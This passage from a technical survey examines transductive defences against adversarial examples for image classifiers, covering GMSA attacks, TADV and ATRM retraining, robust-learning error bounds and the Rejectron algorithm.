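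Chen and colleagues also repeated the defender's training with five random seeds, and the results hardly changed. The attacker's 11.0% may therefore have come from one unusually bad training run. GMSA retrains only once on each candidate batch and keeps the one with the highest recorded loss, so it can select a batch that was merely lucky. Retraining several times on each candidate would reduce this risk but take more computation.

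The evidence that breaking DANN requires attacking several models is stronger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. The MNIST results are the same in the preprint and the published paper, but the CIFAR-10 results differ. In the preprint, the Fixed Point Attack broke DANN on CIFAR-10 without GMSA.

The preprint also tests RMC+, a variant of RMC that recomputes some of its stored attacks with the latest weights. The attacker could see the weights after 100 inputs and attacked the next input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, RMC+ scored 75.1% under PGD-Skip and 60.7% under the Fixed Point Attack, but only 17.6% under GMSA-AVG and 4.8% under GMSA-MIN. On an adversarially trained network, it fell from 71.7% under the Fixed Point Attack to 23.5% under GMSA-MIN, about half of what the static network scored under PGD. Attacking a collection of models therefore made a large difference against RMC+ too. Against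 plain RMC, it made almost no difference in the main tests. But when the attacker could see the weights, GMSA-MIN roughly halved plain RMC's accuracy on the adversarially trained network, from 33.1% under the Fixed Point Attack to 16.8%.

### Attacks that GMSA can miss

The very low scores for DANN, and for RMC on standard networks, are conclusive under the tested conditions because a better attack could only lower them. Where a defence kept some accuracy, as RMC and DENT+ did on adversarially trained networks, the score is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues called the analysis complementary to their own but didn't retest these defences. The team that designed the attacks also ran the five repeats of the RMC experiment.

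Batch B from the threshold example shows what a stronger attack might find. Both inputs are positive, and the attacker may move each by up to 0.06. The Fixed Point Attack starts with a threshold of 0, and the best attack on that threshold is to lower both inputs. The defender then updates the threshold and labels both correctly. The best attack on the new threshold is again to lower both inputs, so the Fixed Point Attack has reached a fixed point without causing any errors.

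GMSA does no better, because lowering both inputs is the best attack on any fixed threshold and therefore on any collection of thresholds, whether the attacker uses the average loss or the smallest. Either method would give a robust accuracy of 100%, but the attacker can cause an error by sending 1.06 and 0.34, so the true robust accuracy is 50%.

This attack works only because the first input moves the threshold, which GMSA does not account for because it never computes how the model responds to the batch. The attack is also fragile. If the defender had trained on a batch whose sum was more than 0.04 lower, the threshold would have been below 0.34 and the second label would have been correct. Chen and colleagues accept that such "brittle" attacks may exist but argue that they are difficult to find. For the threshold, though, an attacker who includes the response term finds the right direction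 in a single gradient step. The same calculation would be practical for DENT+, whose update takes only six steps, but neither the Fixed Point Attack nor GMSA includes it.

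## Retraining with randomness the attacker cannot see

Chen and colleagues proposed two defences that stayed more accurate than a static model under all the attacks they tried, including GMSA. Both adversarially train a new network for every batch. One also matches the network's features to the test inputs, while the other may help only by hiding the model from the attacker.

### Training an eleventh model

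In transductive adversarial training (TADV), the defender waits for the batch and then adversarially trains a new model from scratch. The defender uses fresh private randomness to choose the initial weights and the points from which PGD starts when it attacks the training images. An attacker who knows everything else can train similar models but cannot reproduce the defender's exact model.

With GMSA, the attacker trains ten such models, looks for altered images that fool all of them, and sends these to the defender, who trains an eleventh. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, for 110 passes through the data on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The second column gives the result for a static model with the same design, and the others are for TADV.

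| Data | Static, AutoAttack | AutoAttack transfer | PGD transfer | Fixed Point Attack | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.29% | 72.12% | 59.05% | 58.64% | 54.12% | 57.77% |
| MNIST | 86.61% | 96.07% | 96.48% | 95.47% | 94.27% | 95.48% |

Under the strongest attack, TADV was 8.8 percentage points more accurate than the static model on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 points more accurate on MNIST. It was no less accurate on unaltered images. Chen and colleagues called the gain under attack "somewhat surprising", because adversarial examples often transfer even between very different networks.

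### Matching features as well

The June 2021 preprint presents a related method, adversarial training via representation matching (ATRM), which the published paper replaced with TADV. ATRM combines adversarial training with the feature matching of DANN. Chen and colleagues write the network as F(x) = c(φ(x)), where φ turns an image into internal features and c turns the features into a label. The defender then solves

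$$\min_F\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\in D'}\big[\ell(F(x'),y)\big]+\alpha\,d\big(p^{\phi}_{D'},\,p^{\phi}_{U'}\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad D'=\arg\max_{D'\in N(D)}\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\in D'}\big[\ell(F(x'),y)\big]$$

Here D′ is the training set with every image altered, within the budget, to raise the loss ℓ as far as possible. The first term is therefore ordinary adversarial training. The second measures how much the feature distribution of these attacked training images differs from that of the test batch U′. A discriminator estimates this difference, as in DANN, and the weight α rises from 0 to 0.1 during training. ATRM compares the test batch with attacked training images, which should resemble it more closely from the start than the clean ones DANN uses.

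On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy under any attack was 53.53%, compared with 41.06% for a static, adversarially trained network. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 94.32% and 91.61%. GMSA-AVG was the strongest attack, as it was against TADV.

If learning from the test inputs helped, ATRM should gain more than TADV. The reported gains are hard to compare, because the static networks faced PGD in the preprint and AutoAttack in the published paper. However, the published paper also gives AutoAttack results for what appear to be the preprint's static networks, since their accuracy on unaltered images is the same to two decimal places. Using those results puts both methods on the same footing:

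| | TADV | ATRM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| PGD steps per training image, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, static network under AutoAttack | 45.29% | 39.49% |
| CIFAR-10, lowest accuracy of the defence | 54.12% | 53.53% |
| CIFAR-10, gain in percentage points | 8.8 | 14.0 |
| MNIST, static network under AutoAttack | 86.61% | 88.92% |
| MNIST, lowest accuracy of the defence | 94.27% | 94.32% |
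| MNIST, gain in percentage points | 7.7 | 5.4 |

ATRM gained more on CIFAR-10 and less on MNIST, and the two defences ended up with almost the same accuracy. The networks and training settings differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of matching. Running ATRM with α set to zero would isolate it, but neither paper reports this. The preprint shows that matching without adversarial training provides very little robustness, since DANN, with the same type of network, scored 0.08% on CIFAR-10 under GMSA-MIN.

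### Does TADV use the batch at all?

TADV does not appear to learn from the test batch, although Chen and colleagues describe it as retraining "on a new batch of test-time data". They mention no loss on the test inputs in their detailed account, and the training settings are those of ordinary adversarial training, which needs true labels that the defender does not have for the batch.

The instructions for the published code, *eval transductive robustness* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022), also suggest that the TADV models already existed when the attack began, although they don't prove it. For TADV, one script trains "all models needed" and another evaluates them. The separate training script for DANN, which must train on each attacked batch, produces only a base model.

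If TADV does ignore the batch, the attacker no longer faces a bilevel problem, because nothing in the batch can change the model. The problem also splits into a separate one for each image. With F_r for the model that the random choices r produce, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{x'\in N(x)}\;\Pr_r\big[F_r(x')\ne y\big]$$

The defender would then gain only because the attacker doesn't know the outcome, as with the coin toss between Left and Right, and would be just as safe labelling one image at a time. If the defence ignored the batch, that would also explain why GMSA-AVG worked best. Ten independently trained models are a random sample of what the defender might produce, so their average loss estimates the expected loss that the attacker wants to raise. The rounds of GMSA would only add models to this sample, and the attacker could train all ten beforehand.

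### What a hidden model gains

Hiding the model can help even if the defender learns nothing from the test inputs. For any image x with true label y,

$$\min_{x'\in N(x)}\Pr_r\big[F_r(x')=y\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_{x'\in N(x)}\mathbf{1}\{F_r(x')=y\}\Big]$$

On the left-hand side, the attacker must choose one altered image before the defender picks a model. The right-hand side is the average robust accuracy of static models trained in the same way, where the attacker sees each model first and can tailor the image to it. A hidden model is therefore at least as robust as those static models are on average.

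How much the defender gains by hiding the model depends on whether the possible models share adversarial examples. Suppose the defender picks one of three models at random, and each can be fooled by some altered version of an image. A static model would always fail on this image. If no altered version fools more than one model, the hidden model is right two thirds of the time. If a single version fools all three, hiding the choice doesn't help.

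Independently trained robust networks seem to share only some of their adversarial examples. The static CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 14.2 points more accurate under PGD transferred from a separately trained copy than under direct PGD, without any retraining at test time. Similarly, TADV's accuracy of 59.05% under transferred PGD is 13.8 points higher than the static model's 45.29% under direct AutoAttack. The usual weakness of transfer attacks could therefore account for the whole gain.

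The attacker recovered 4.9 of those 13.8 points by using ten models instead of one. Some of the remainder may be due to a weaker attack, since the static model was tested against the full AutoAttack suite, whereas the attack on TADV ran PGD only once, from a random start and with the cross-entropy loss.

The comparison is still a fair measure of security if the defender can keep the model secret, because a real attacker then has to rely on transfer. But it can't show that the defender learned anything useful from the batch.

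### Retraining with and without the batch

The most direct evidence comes from *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023), by Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, a team that includes everyone who proposed TADV. Their defence retrains on the batch and can also decline to label an input. In one experiment they switched off its ability to decline and compared retraining with and without the batch.

Their way of using the batch is to extend adversarial training to it. The model labels each test input, PGD looks for a nearby image that would change this label, and training pushes the model to keep it. This part of the loss carried 15% of the weight and applied only in the second half of training. The results were:

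| Data | Attack | Retrained without the batch | Retrained with the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GMSA-AVG | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | GMSA-MIN | 55.6% | 60.1% |
| MNIST | GMSA-AVG | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| MNIST | GMSA-MIN | 94.2% | 91.4% |

GMSA-AVG was the stronger attack in every case. Under it, using the batch made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on MNIST. Using the batch raised accuracy by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 under GMSA-MIN, but an attacker would choose GMSA-AVG instead.

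Palumbo and colleagues suggest that knowing the test inputs doesn't help on MNIST because robust predictions are easy to get without them. That could explain why performance doesn't improve, but not why it gets worse. It may get worse because the model has to train on its own predicted labels. If an attacked digit already has the wrong label, training on that label makes the error more stable.

The hidden model kept an advantage without the batch. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a static ResNet-20 scored 47.8% on CIFAR-10 under direct PGD, 3.8 points less than the hidden model. The paper also reports 44.8% for a static model under AutoAttack, 6.8 points less than the hidden model. The size of the gain from secrecy therefore depends a good deal on which attack the static model faces.

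This experiment supports secrecy as the explanation, but it covered only one way of using the batch, and no repeated runs were reported. Feature matching, as in ATRM, might still contribute.

### Tests that would settle more

Neither team reports a test in which the attacker knows the random seed, though such a test would be useful. If TADV ignores the batch, an attacker with the seed and the full training recipe could reproduce the defender's model exactly and attack it directly, and the defence would lose its whole advantage over a static model. The seed alone would not be enough to reproduce ATRM's model, which also depends on the batch. Any advantage ATRM kept against the strongest attacks would then have to come from the test inputs.

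Another test would be to train the secret model before the batch arrives. For a version of TADV that ignores the batch, the timing can't change the result in a single round, because the model comes from the same distribution either way. If the published scripts work as their descriptions suggest, the original experiment was already a test of this kind.

Earlier randomised defences have a poor record, which is a reason to test this one against larger attack ensembles. Neither team attacked more than ten models at once. An altered image that fools ten particular models may be overfitted to them, and adding models should reduce this. If accuracy kept falling towards that of the static model as the ensemble grew, the defence would mainly be making the attacker train more models. If accuracy levelled off well above that, the models' weaknesses would differ too much for a single altered image to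 exploit them all.

Chen and colleagues also retrained ATRM with five different seeds and tested each model on the same attacked images. Accuracy hardly varied, so the defender doesn't depend on a lucky training run. But the models could have similar accuracy whether or not they fail on the same images. If they do fail on the same images, an attacker could train some models privately, keep only the altered images that fool nearly all of them, and submit those repeatedly. Goodfellow raised this objection to fixed models, and new random weights would not overcome it. Comparing the models' answers image by image would show how much their errors overlap, without requiring a new attack.

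### A training run for every batch

TADV needs a full adversarial training run before it can label anything. For CIFAR-10, the run takes 110 passes through 50,000 training images, with ten PGD steps for each attacked image. The attacker needs about ten such runs to build the ensemble. Palumbo and colleagues consider this kind of retraining suitable only when predictions can be delayed and the batch is about as large as the training set, which keeps the computation per image low.

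If training does not use the test inputs, the defender could train a stock of secret models before those inputs arrive and use a new one for each batch. Using one model for many batches would require less training, but the attacker could then learn about the model from the labels it returns. The tests of TADV did not cover this risk.

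## What has been proved for small perturbations

The experiments with TADV and ATRM left open whether a defender can learn anything useful from attacked inputs. Two theoretical papers from 2021 gave reasons to think so. Montasser and colleagues proved an error bound for a learner that uses the attacked batch, far better than any bound then known for static models. The bound still holds, but static learners have since matched it. In a June 2021 preprint, Chen and colleagues claimed to have found a task on which transductive learning succeeds and every static learner fails. That claim contradicts a known lower bound unless the defender hides part of the training data from the attacker.

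Both papers are about sample complexity, the number of labelled training examples a learner needs to bring its error below a chosen level with high probability. This number usually grows with the VC dimension of the learner's class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The bounds below are for tasks with two labels.

### A learner that checks around every input

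In the setting of Montasser and colleagues, the defender has n labelled training examples and receives n test inputs. The attacker knows both sets and the learner, and may move each test input by up to ε. The learner then picks any classifier h from its class that meets two conditions. For every training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) and every received test input x′ⱼ,

$$h(x)=y_i\;\text{ whenever }\|x-x_i\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad\quad h(x)=h(x'_j)\;\text{ whenever }\|x-x'_j\|\le\varepsilon$$

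The condition on the training examples is the usual aim of adversarial training. The condition on the test inputs only requires h to give the same label to everything within ε of a received input, so it doesn't depend on the true labels.

In the earlier example of a transductive learner on a line, the labelled examples were at 1 (class A) and at 9 (class B), and the only gap wider than 1 in the first batch was between 6.1 and 8.6. With a budget of 1, the boundary has to be at least 1 away from every received input, so it must lie between 7.1 and 7.6. The input received as 6.1 could have started anywhere from 5.1 to 7.1, and all of those points are on the A side.

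This is the main idea of the proof. The defender never sees the original test inputs, but each lies within ε of the received version, so h must give both the same label. Any mistake on an altered input is therefore also a mistake on the original. The originals come from the same distribution as the training examples, so an ordinary counting argument applies to them:

1. Put the n training inputs and the n original test inputs together. Since all 2n come from the same distribution, the split into training and test halves is as good as random.
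2. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension VC can label 2n points in at most about (2n)^VC ways. For VC = 10 and n = 10,000, that is about 2¹⁴³, a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ conceivable labellings.
3. Take one of these labellings, and suppose it contains s mistakes. The learner can choose it only if all s mistakes fall in the test half, because h has to be right on the training half. The probability of that is at most 2⁻ˢ.
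4. Add up this probability over all the labellings. The chance that any labelling with s or more mistakes gets through is at most (2n)^VC · 2⁻ˢ.

With s = 150, this chance is below 1%. So with more than 99% probability, the learner makes fewer than 150 mistakes on 10,000 attacked inputs. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{VC}\cdot\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

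The attacker can influence which of the permitted labellings the learner chooses, but this doesn't matter because the last step covers all of them at once.

Montasser and colleagues give the main result as VC·log(2n)/n, without specifying the base of the logarithm. Their proof uses powers of 2, so the base is 2. For VC = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is then 1.4%, while a natural logarithm would give 1.0%.

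The guarantee also covers an attacker who alters the training inputs within the budget, as long as the labels are still correct. The paper describes this as the first non-trivial guarantee of its kind. The bound also holds if the VC dimension is replaced by a smaller number that counts only the labellings a classifier can produce while staying constant around each point. A larger budget allows fewer such labellings.

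### When no classifier is perfect

The first bound assumes that some classifier in the class makes no robust errors at all. Without that assumption, there may be no h that meets both conditions everywhere. The learner then looks at two failure rates, the share of training examples on which h is not robustly correct and the share of test inputs around which its label changes. It picks the classifier for which the larger of the two is smallest. The bound becomes

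$$\text{error}\;\le\;2\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{VC}/n}\right)$$

OPT is the lowest robust error that any classifier in the class can achieve. The factor of 2 arises because the chosen h may mislabel a share of about OPT of the original inputs and, for another share of about OPT, may label the received input differently from the original input. For VC = 10 and n = 10,000, the square root is 3.2%, but the O(·) means that it is multiplied by an unspecified constant.

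### The price of a doubled budget

In both bounds, OPT is measured against an attacker with a budget of 2ε, although the real attacker has only ε. The attacker may already have moved an input by ε towards the boundary, and the learner then requires the classifier's label to be constant within ε of the perturbed input. A good classifier is sure to pass this check only if it is correct everywhere within 2ε of the original input. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the guarantee therefore depends on how well the best classifier would do at 16/255. If it would fail on half of the images at that budget, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing.

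This is a weakness of the learner, not only of the proof. Suppose that negatives sit at −1.4 and positives at +1.4, that both are equally common, and that the budget is 1. A threshold at 0 is perfectly robust, since the attacker can bring the inputs no closer than −0.4 and +0.4. But if the attacker does that, this threshold fails the learner's check on every test input, because the points within 1 of +0.4 run from −0.6 to 1.4 and so lie on both sides of it, as do the points within 1 of −0.4. A threshold at 1 fails on only half of the training examples and half of the test inputs, so the learner chooses it, or another equally bad one, and gives every test input the same label. Half of these labels are wrong, whereas ordinary adversarial training would have got them all right.

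Montasser and colleagues point out that the difference can be as large as possible. They describe classes of VC dimension 1 for which some classifier is perfect at the original budget, but every classifier always fails when it is doubled.

The bound is also hard to apply to neural networks. A deep network's VC dimension is generally too large for the bound to be below 100% at the usual training-set sizes, and training can only approximate the search for h. The paper still suggests, based on the theory, running adversarial training on the labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs together. The defence that Palumbo and colleagues tested does this, but it gained nothing from the test batch under the strongest attack.

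### Static learners catch up

In 2021, the best bound for static learners came from *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), by the same three researchers. The title includes "Only Improperly" because, for some classes with a VC dimension of 1, adversarial training and any other static learner that must return a classifier from the class itself can fail however many examples they have. The 2019 learner avoids this by combining many classifiers from the class into one that may lie outside it.

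Its error bound is roughly VC·VC*/n, where VC* is the dual VC dimension. This swaps the roles of points and classifiers, so VC* is the largest number of classifiers that can give every possible combination of answers as the input varies. According to *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026), VC* can be as large as 2^(VC+1) − 1. For VC = 10 that is 2,047, so with 10,000 examples the bound exceeds 200% even before logarithmic factors and therefore guarantees nothing. For linear classifiers, however, VC* equals VC, and the same formula gives about 1%.

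The comparison also favoured the transductive learner, because its OPT was defined at twice the perturbation budget. Later researchers gave static learners a similar concession, called tolerance, and obtained bounds that were no longer exponential in the VC dimension but grew with the number of input coordinates. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds for static learners without tolerance as exponential in the VC dimension.

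Two papers closed the gap in 2026. In August, Montasser proved that a static learner's error can be of order VC/n if a perfect robust classifier exists, with OPT measured at the single budget. In September, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved the same bound by a different method, and also bounded the error by OPT + O(√(VC/n)) when no classifier is perfect. Apart from constants, these bounds are the best possible even for learning without an attacker.

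Both methods use bagging, in which the learner trains many classifiers on random samples of the training data and takes a majority vote. In the version by Hanneke and Shaeiri, the learner includes each training example in a sample with probability ½, then trains a robust classifier on that sample. A single robustly trained classifier may have a weak spot near almost every new input. But classifiers trained on different samples tend to have weak spots in different places, so an altered input that fools one usually doesn't fool most.

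In the earlier example of three models, where no altered image fooled more than one of them, a defender who secretly picked one model was right two thirds of the time. A majority vote of the three would be right every time and would not need to be kept secret.

To bound the error, Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out each training example in turn and ask whether the vote of classifiers trained without it can be fooled near it. They prove that this happens for at most 60·VC of the examples, however many there are. The argument is again one of counting:

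1. A classifier that has trained on an example labels every permitted version of it correctly, assuming that a perfect robust classifier exists.
2. If the vote fails on an example, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong on the same altered version.
3. If this happened for many examples, a typical classifier's mistakes would reveal many of the examples missing from its sample.
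4. A class with a small VC dimension can't produce enough different patterns of mistakes to convey that much information.

For VC = 10 and n = 10,000, the limit of 60·VC corresponds to an error of 6%. The table compares the three bounds when a perfect robust classifier exists. Its first row assumes the worst case for VC* and omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the other rows omit the small confidence term.

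| Learner | Bound on the error | With VC = 10 and n = 10,000 | Examples needed for 1% | Budget at which a perfect classifier must exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, 2019 | VC·VC*/n | Over 100% | About 2 million | ε |
| Transductive, 2021 | VC·log₂(2n)/n | 1.4% | About 15,000 | 2ε |
| Static, September 2026 | 60·VC/n | 6% | 60,000 | ε |

The transductive bound is still the smallest at these sizes, but only because of the constant of 60, which comes from a proof designed to be short. As n grows, log₂(2n) eventually exceeds any constant.

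These results also answer two questions that Montasser and colleagues left open. The first was whether a static learner could match their guarantee if it too were compared with OPT at the doubled budget. The 2026 learners match it even when compared with OPT at the single budget. The second was whether a transductive learner could compete with OPT at the single budget. It can, because a defender can run the new static learner and ignore the test batch.

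The remaining difference is in computation. The transductive learner has to find only one classifier per batch. Hanneke and Shaeiri's exact vote runs over all 2ⁿ possible samples, although a number of random samples proportional to VC* is enough to approximate it. Montasser proves that for some classes, no learner that uses robust training as a black box can succeed with fewer than VC* training runs, even with unlimited data. For VC = 10 this can mean 2,047 runs, though the defender has to do them only once.

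### Why a batch method does not convert into a static one

Without an attacker, transductive and static learning need about the same number of examples, because the defender can convert either kind of method into the other. The less obvious direction is the one mentioned earlier, in which the defender hides a new input x among training examples:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
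2. Keep the labels of one half, and remove them from the other.
3. Replace one of the unlabelled examples with x, shuffle, and run the transductive method on the result as if it were a test batch.
4. Return the label that the method gives to x.

Since x comes from the same distribution as the other examples in its batch, it is as likely to be mislabelled as any of them. The static error therefore equals the average error on a batch.

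An attacker breaks this symmetry. Suppose a transductive method makes at most one mistake in a batch of 100, but the attacker can choose which point it gets wrong. The method's robust error is 1%. The converted classifier is scored only on its prediction for x, so the attacker makes the method fail on x every time, and the converted classifier's robust error is 100%.

The bagging results show that static learners can do as well as learners that use a batch, at least for bounds that depend only on the VC dimension. In 2021 the failed conversion suggested that robust learning might be easier with a batch, but the failure of one conversion doesn't rule out other static learners.

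### A claimed separation with one test input

The bounds so far have to hold for every distribution of data. On a particular distribution, transduction might still have a clear advantage. The theorem in the June 2021 preprint by Chen and colleagues uses data with d coordinates and two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input with label y is

$$x = y\mu+\sigma\zeta$$

where μ is the centre of the positive class, with ‖μ‖² = d, and ζ is standard Gaussian noise in every coordinate. The noise variance σ² is of order √d, so each coordinate alone says little about the label, but all of them together say a lot. The defender doesn't know μ and has n training examples. There is a single test input, and the attacker may change each of its coordinates by up to ε.

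The theorem states that for any small ν, and for suitable d and n, every static learner has a robust error of at least ½(1 − ν), while a certain transductive rule has an error of at most ν. The rule works as follows:

1. Before the input arrives, split the training set D into D₁ and D₂. Multiply each example in D₂ by its label and take the average, which gives a direction θ that roughly separates the classes.
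2. When the altered input x′ arrives, tilt θ towards it to obtain a classifier that labels x′ positive by a set margin. Tilt θ away from it to obtain another that labels x′ negative by the same margin.
3. Count how many examples in D₁ each classifier fails to label correctly by a chosen margin. Give x′ the label preferred by the one with fewer failures.

If the true label is positive, then x′ contains μ, so tilting θ towards x′ brings it slightly closer to the correct direction. The classifier that labels x′ correctly therefore also does slightly better on other data.

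The half of the theorem about static learners rests on *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). They proved that robust learning on Gaussian data of this kind needs many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates their result for any function that turns n samples into a binary classifier, with an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if n is too small.

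With one test input and no private randomness, the transductive rule amounts to a static classifier, so the lower bound applies to it. Its robust error must then be close to one half rather than zero, so the two halves of the theorem can't both be true of the same attacker.

The mistake is in the proof of the upper bound. Chen and colleagues first show that the classifier with the right answer has a lower true error rate, and this part holds for every change the attacker may make. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to conclude that this classifier will also fail less often on D₁. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much an average over independent samples is likely to differ from its expected value, but it requires that the classifier being measured not depend on those samples. Here both classifiers depend on x′, and an attacker who knows D can pick an x′ for which D₁ is misleading.

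### How the attacker erases the evidence

A simple attack shows why no rule can do well against an attacker who knows D. Suppose that nature draws each coordinate of μ from a standard normal distribution, so that ‖μ‖² is close to d. The best estimate of μ from the training data is

$$m=\frac{1}{n+\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i$$

and given D, the remaining error μ − m is as likely to take any value r as the opposite value −r. The attacker knows y and sends

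$$x' = x-ym = y(\mu-m)+\sigma\zeta$$

A positive input with remaining error r looks exactly like a negative input with remaining error −r. Since these are equally likely, x′ contains no evidence about the label, and every rule is wrong half the time.

The attack has to stay within the budget. When n is much smaller than σ², a typical coordinate of m has magnitude about √n/σ, and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack is therefore almost always possible if n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that n is at most ε²σ²/(16 log d), an eighth of that threshold.

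The argument also holds for a batch of test inputs. If the attacker alters every input in this way, reversing r and all the labels together leaves the received inputs unchanged. The defender may be able to sort the batch into two groups, but can't tell which group is positive. Private randomness doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't use anything that randomness could hide. So if the attacker knows the training data and alters every input, transduction has no advantage over a static model on this task, whatever the batch size.

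*Robust Alignment*, by contrast, considers unlabelled examples that no attacker has altered. It finds that in the Gaussian model, on the order of √d extra examples of this kind can make up for the shortage of labelled ones.

This is consistent with both the guarantee of Montasser and colleagues and Hanneke and Shaeiri's finding that robustness needs no extra examples. Linear classifiers on d coordinates have a VC dimension of about d, and n is much smaller than d here, so the bound of Montasser and colleagues exceeds 100%. Hanneke and Shaeiri's finding concerns the hardest distribution for each class, whereas the Gaussian data make ordinary learning unusually easy but not robust learning.

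### The theorem with its missing condition

The proof works if the attacker has to choose x′ without knowing D₁. D₁ is then a fair sample for comparing the two classifiers, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and the rule's error is at most ν. The examples themselves have to be secret. Hiding only how a known training set is split would not be enough, because the attack above uses all of D and works against any rule.

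With that condition, however, the theorem no longer separates transductive from static learning, because it compares a transductive rule that relies on hidden data with static classifiers that the attacker can see. The advantage comes from secrecy, as it does with TADV. If D₁ is secret, the defender can also use it to build an ordinary static classifier, by multiplying each example by its label, averaging the results, and checking whether x′ points in the same direction as the average. An attacker who doesn't know D₁ can't target the random errors in that average. So for budgets well below 1, the part of x′ that comes from μ outweighs anything the attacker can add, and the static classifier is also right with high probability.

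Chen and colleagues no longer list the theorem among the results in the published version of their paper.

### Guarantees that do not need a hard problem

The bound of Montasser and colleagues holds for every change within the budget, including changes that no practical algorithm could find, so it does not depend on the attacker's bilevel problem being hard to solve. It also holds for every classifier that meets the learner's conditions, even if the attacker chooses which one the defender gets. In bilevel terms, the theorem limits the value of the attacker's outer problem whichever solution the inner problem returns.

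No theorem in this section shows that the difficulty of the attacker's bilevel problem helps the defender. In the Gaussian task, this difficulty may offer little protection, because an attacker who knows the training data can defeat every possible update procedure without running the defence. The attacker only has to compute one average and add it to or subtract it from each input.

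## Combining retraining with the option to refuse

The guarantees for small perturbations don't cover an attacker who exceeds the size limit, as real attackers often do. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) mention spammers who get explicit images past a filter by laying a large coloured rectangle over them. The paper lets the attacker replace test inputs with anything, and proves that a learner can still make few errors if it sees the whole unlabelled batch and may decline to label some inputs.

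### Why the learner needs both the batch and the option to reject

Suppose each input is a number, and the true rule labels everything inside some interval positive and everything outside it negative. The training data contain negatives at 2 and 9 and positives at 4 and 6, so the interval must begin somewhere between 2 and 4 and end somewhere between 6 and 9. A learner that has to label every input must guess the endpoints, and an attacker who knows the true interval can place the whole batch between the guessed and true endpoints, where the learner's labels are wrong. If the learner may refuse inputs, it can avoid all errors by refusing everything in the two gaps.

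In this case the training data alone are enough to determine where to reject. They are not enough if all the training examples are negative, as they might be for somebody building a filter for illegal images with no such images to train on. A positive interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. Rejecting every gap would mean rejecting every new number, while labelling every gap negative would let the attacker fill the batch with positives.

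The learner can use the unlabelled batch to limit its errors. The interval contains no training examples, so it fits inside a single gap. The learner can choose a number k, reject the gaps that contain more than k test inputs, and label everything else negative. If the attacker puts more than k inputs in the interval, the learner rejects them, and otherwise it makes at most k errors. Goodfellow's attacker, who finds one misclassified input and submits it thousands of times, fails for the same reason.

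No learner can be guaranteed to reject only a small share of the inputs it receives, because the attacker may have replaced them all with noise. Goldwasser and colleagues instead count how many of the original, pre-attack test inputs the learner would have rejected. Their guarantee can therefore hold even if the attacker alters every input and the learner rejects them all, leaving the defender with no labels.

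### Rejectron

Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class of classifiers with a limited VC dimension. It assumes that the true rule belongs to the class. With τ for the share of errors the defender will tolerate, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training example, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
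3. If c and h disagree on more than a share τ of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label whatever remains.

In the example with only negative training examples, h labels everything negative and c is an interval covering the most crowded gap.

Ordinary training can carry out step 2. The learner builds an artificial dataset in which each of the n training examples appears n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each remaining test input appears once with the opposite of h's label. It then searches for the classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset. Disagreeing with h on a single training example would add n + 1 errors, more than a classifier could avoid on all the test inputs combined, so the search returns the c that step 2 requires. Each round rejects more than a share τ of the batch, so there are fewer than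 1/τ rounds.

The error rate stays low because the true rule is a candidate for c. It agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees exactly where h is wrong. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction τ of the batch, step 2 would find the true rule, or a classifier that disagrees with h even more often, and the algorithm would continue.

Rejections of the original inputs stay low because Rejectron never rejects a training example. The original test inputs come from the same distribution, so a filter that accepts every training example is unlikely to reject many of them. The proof uses the same kind of counting argument as the bound for small perturbations. There are more possibilities to count, however, because the filter depends on up to 1/τ classifiers as well as h. Lowering τ therefore raises the limit on rejections, and the two limits are about equal at

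$$\tau^*=\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{VC}\,\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron mislabels at most a share τ* of the batch and would reject at most a share τ* of the original inputs, whatever the attacker sends. This holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the true rule, h and the algorithm. Because the algorithm is deterministic, such an attacker can work out which inputs the defender would reject from any batch, so the guarantee doesn't rely on secrecy or on the bilevel problem being hard to solve.

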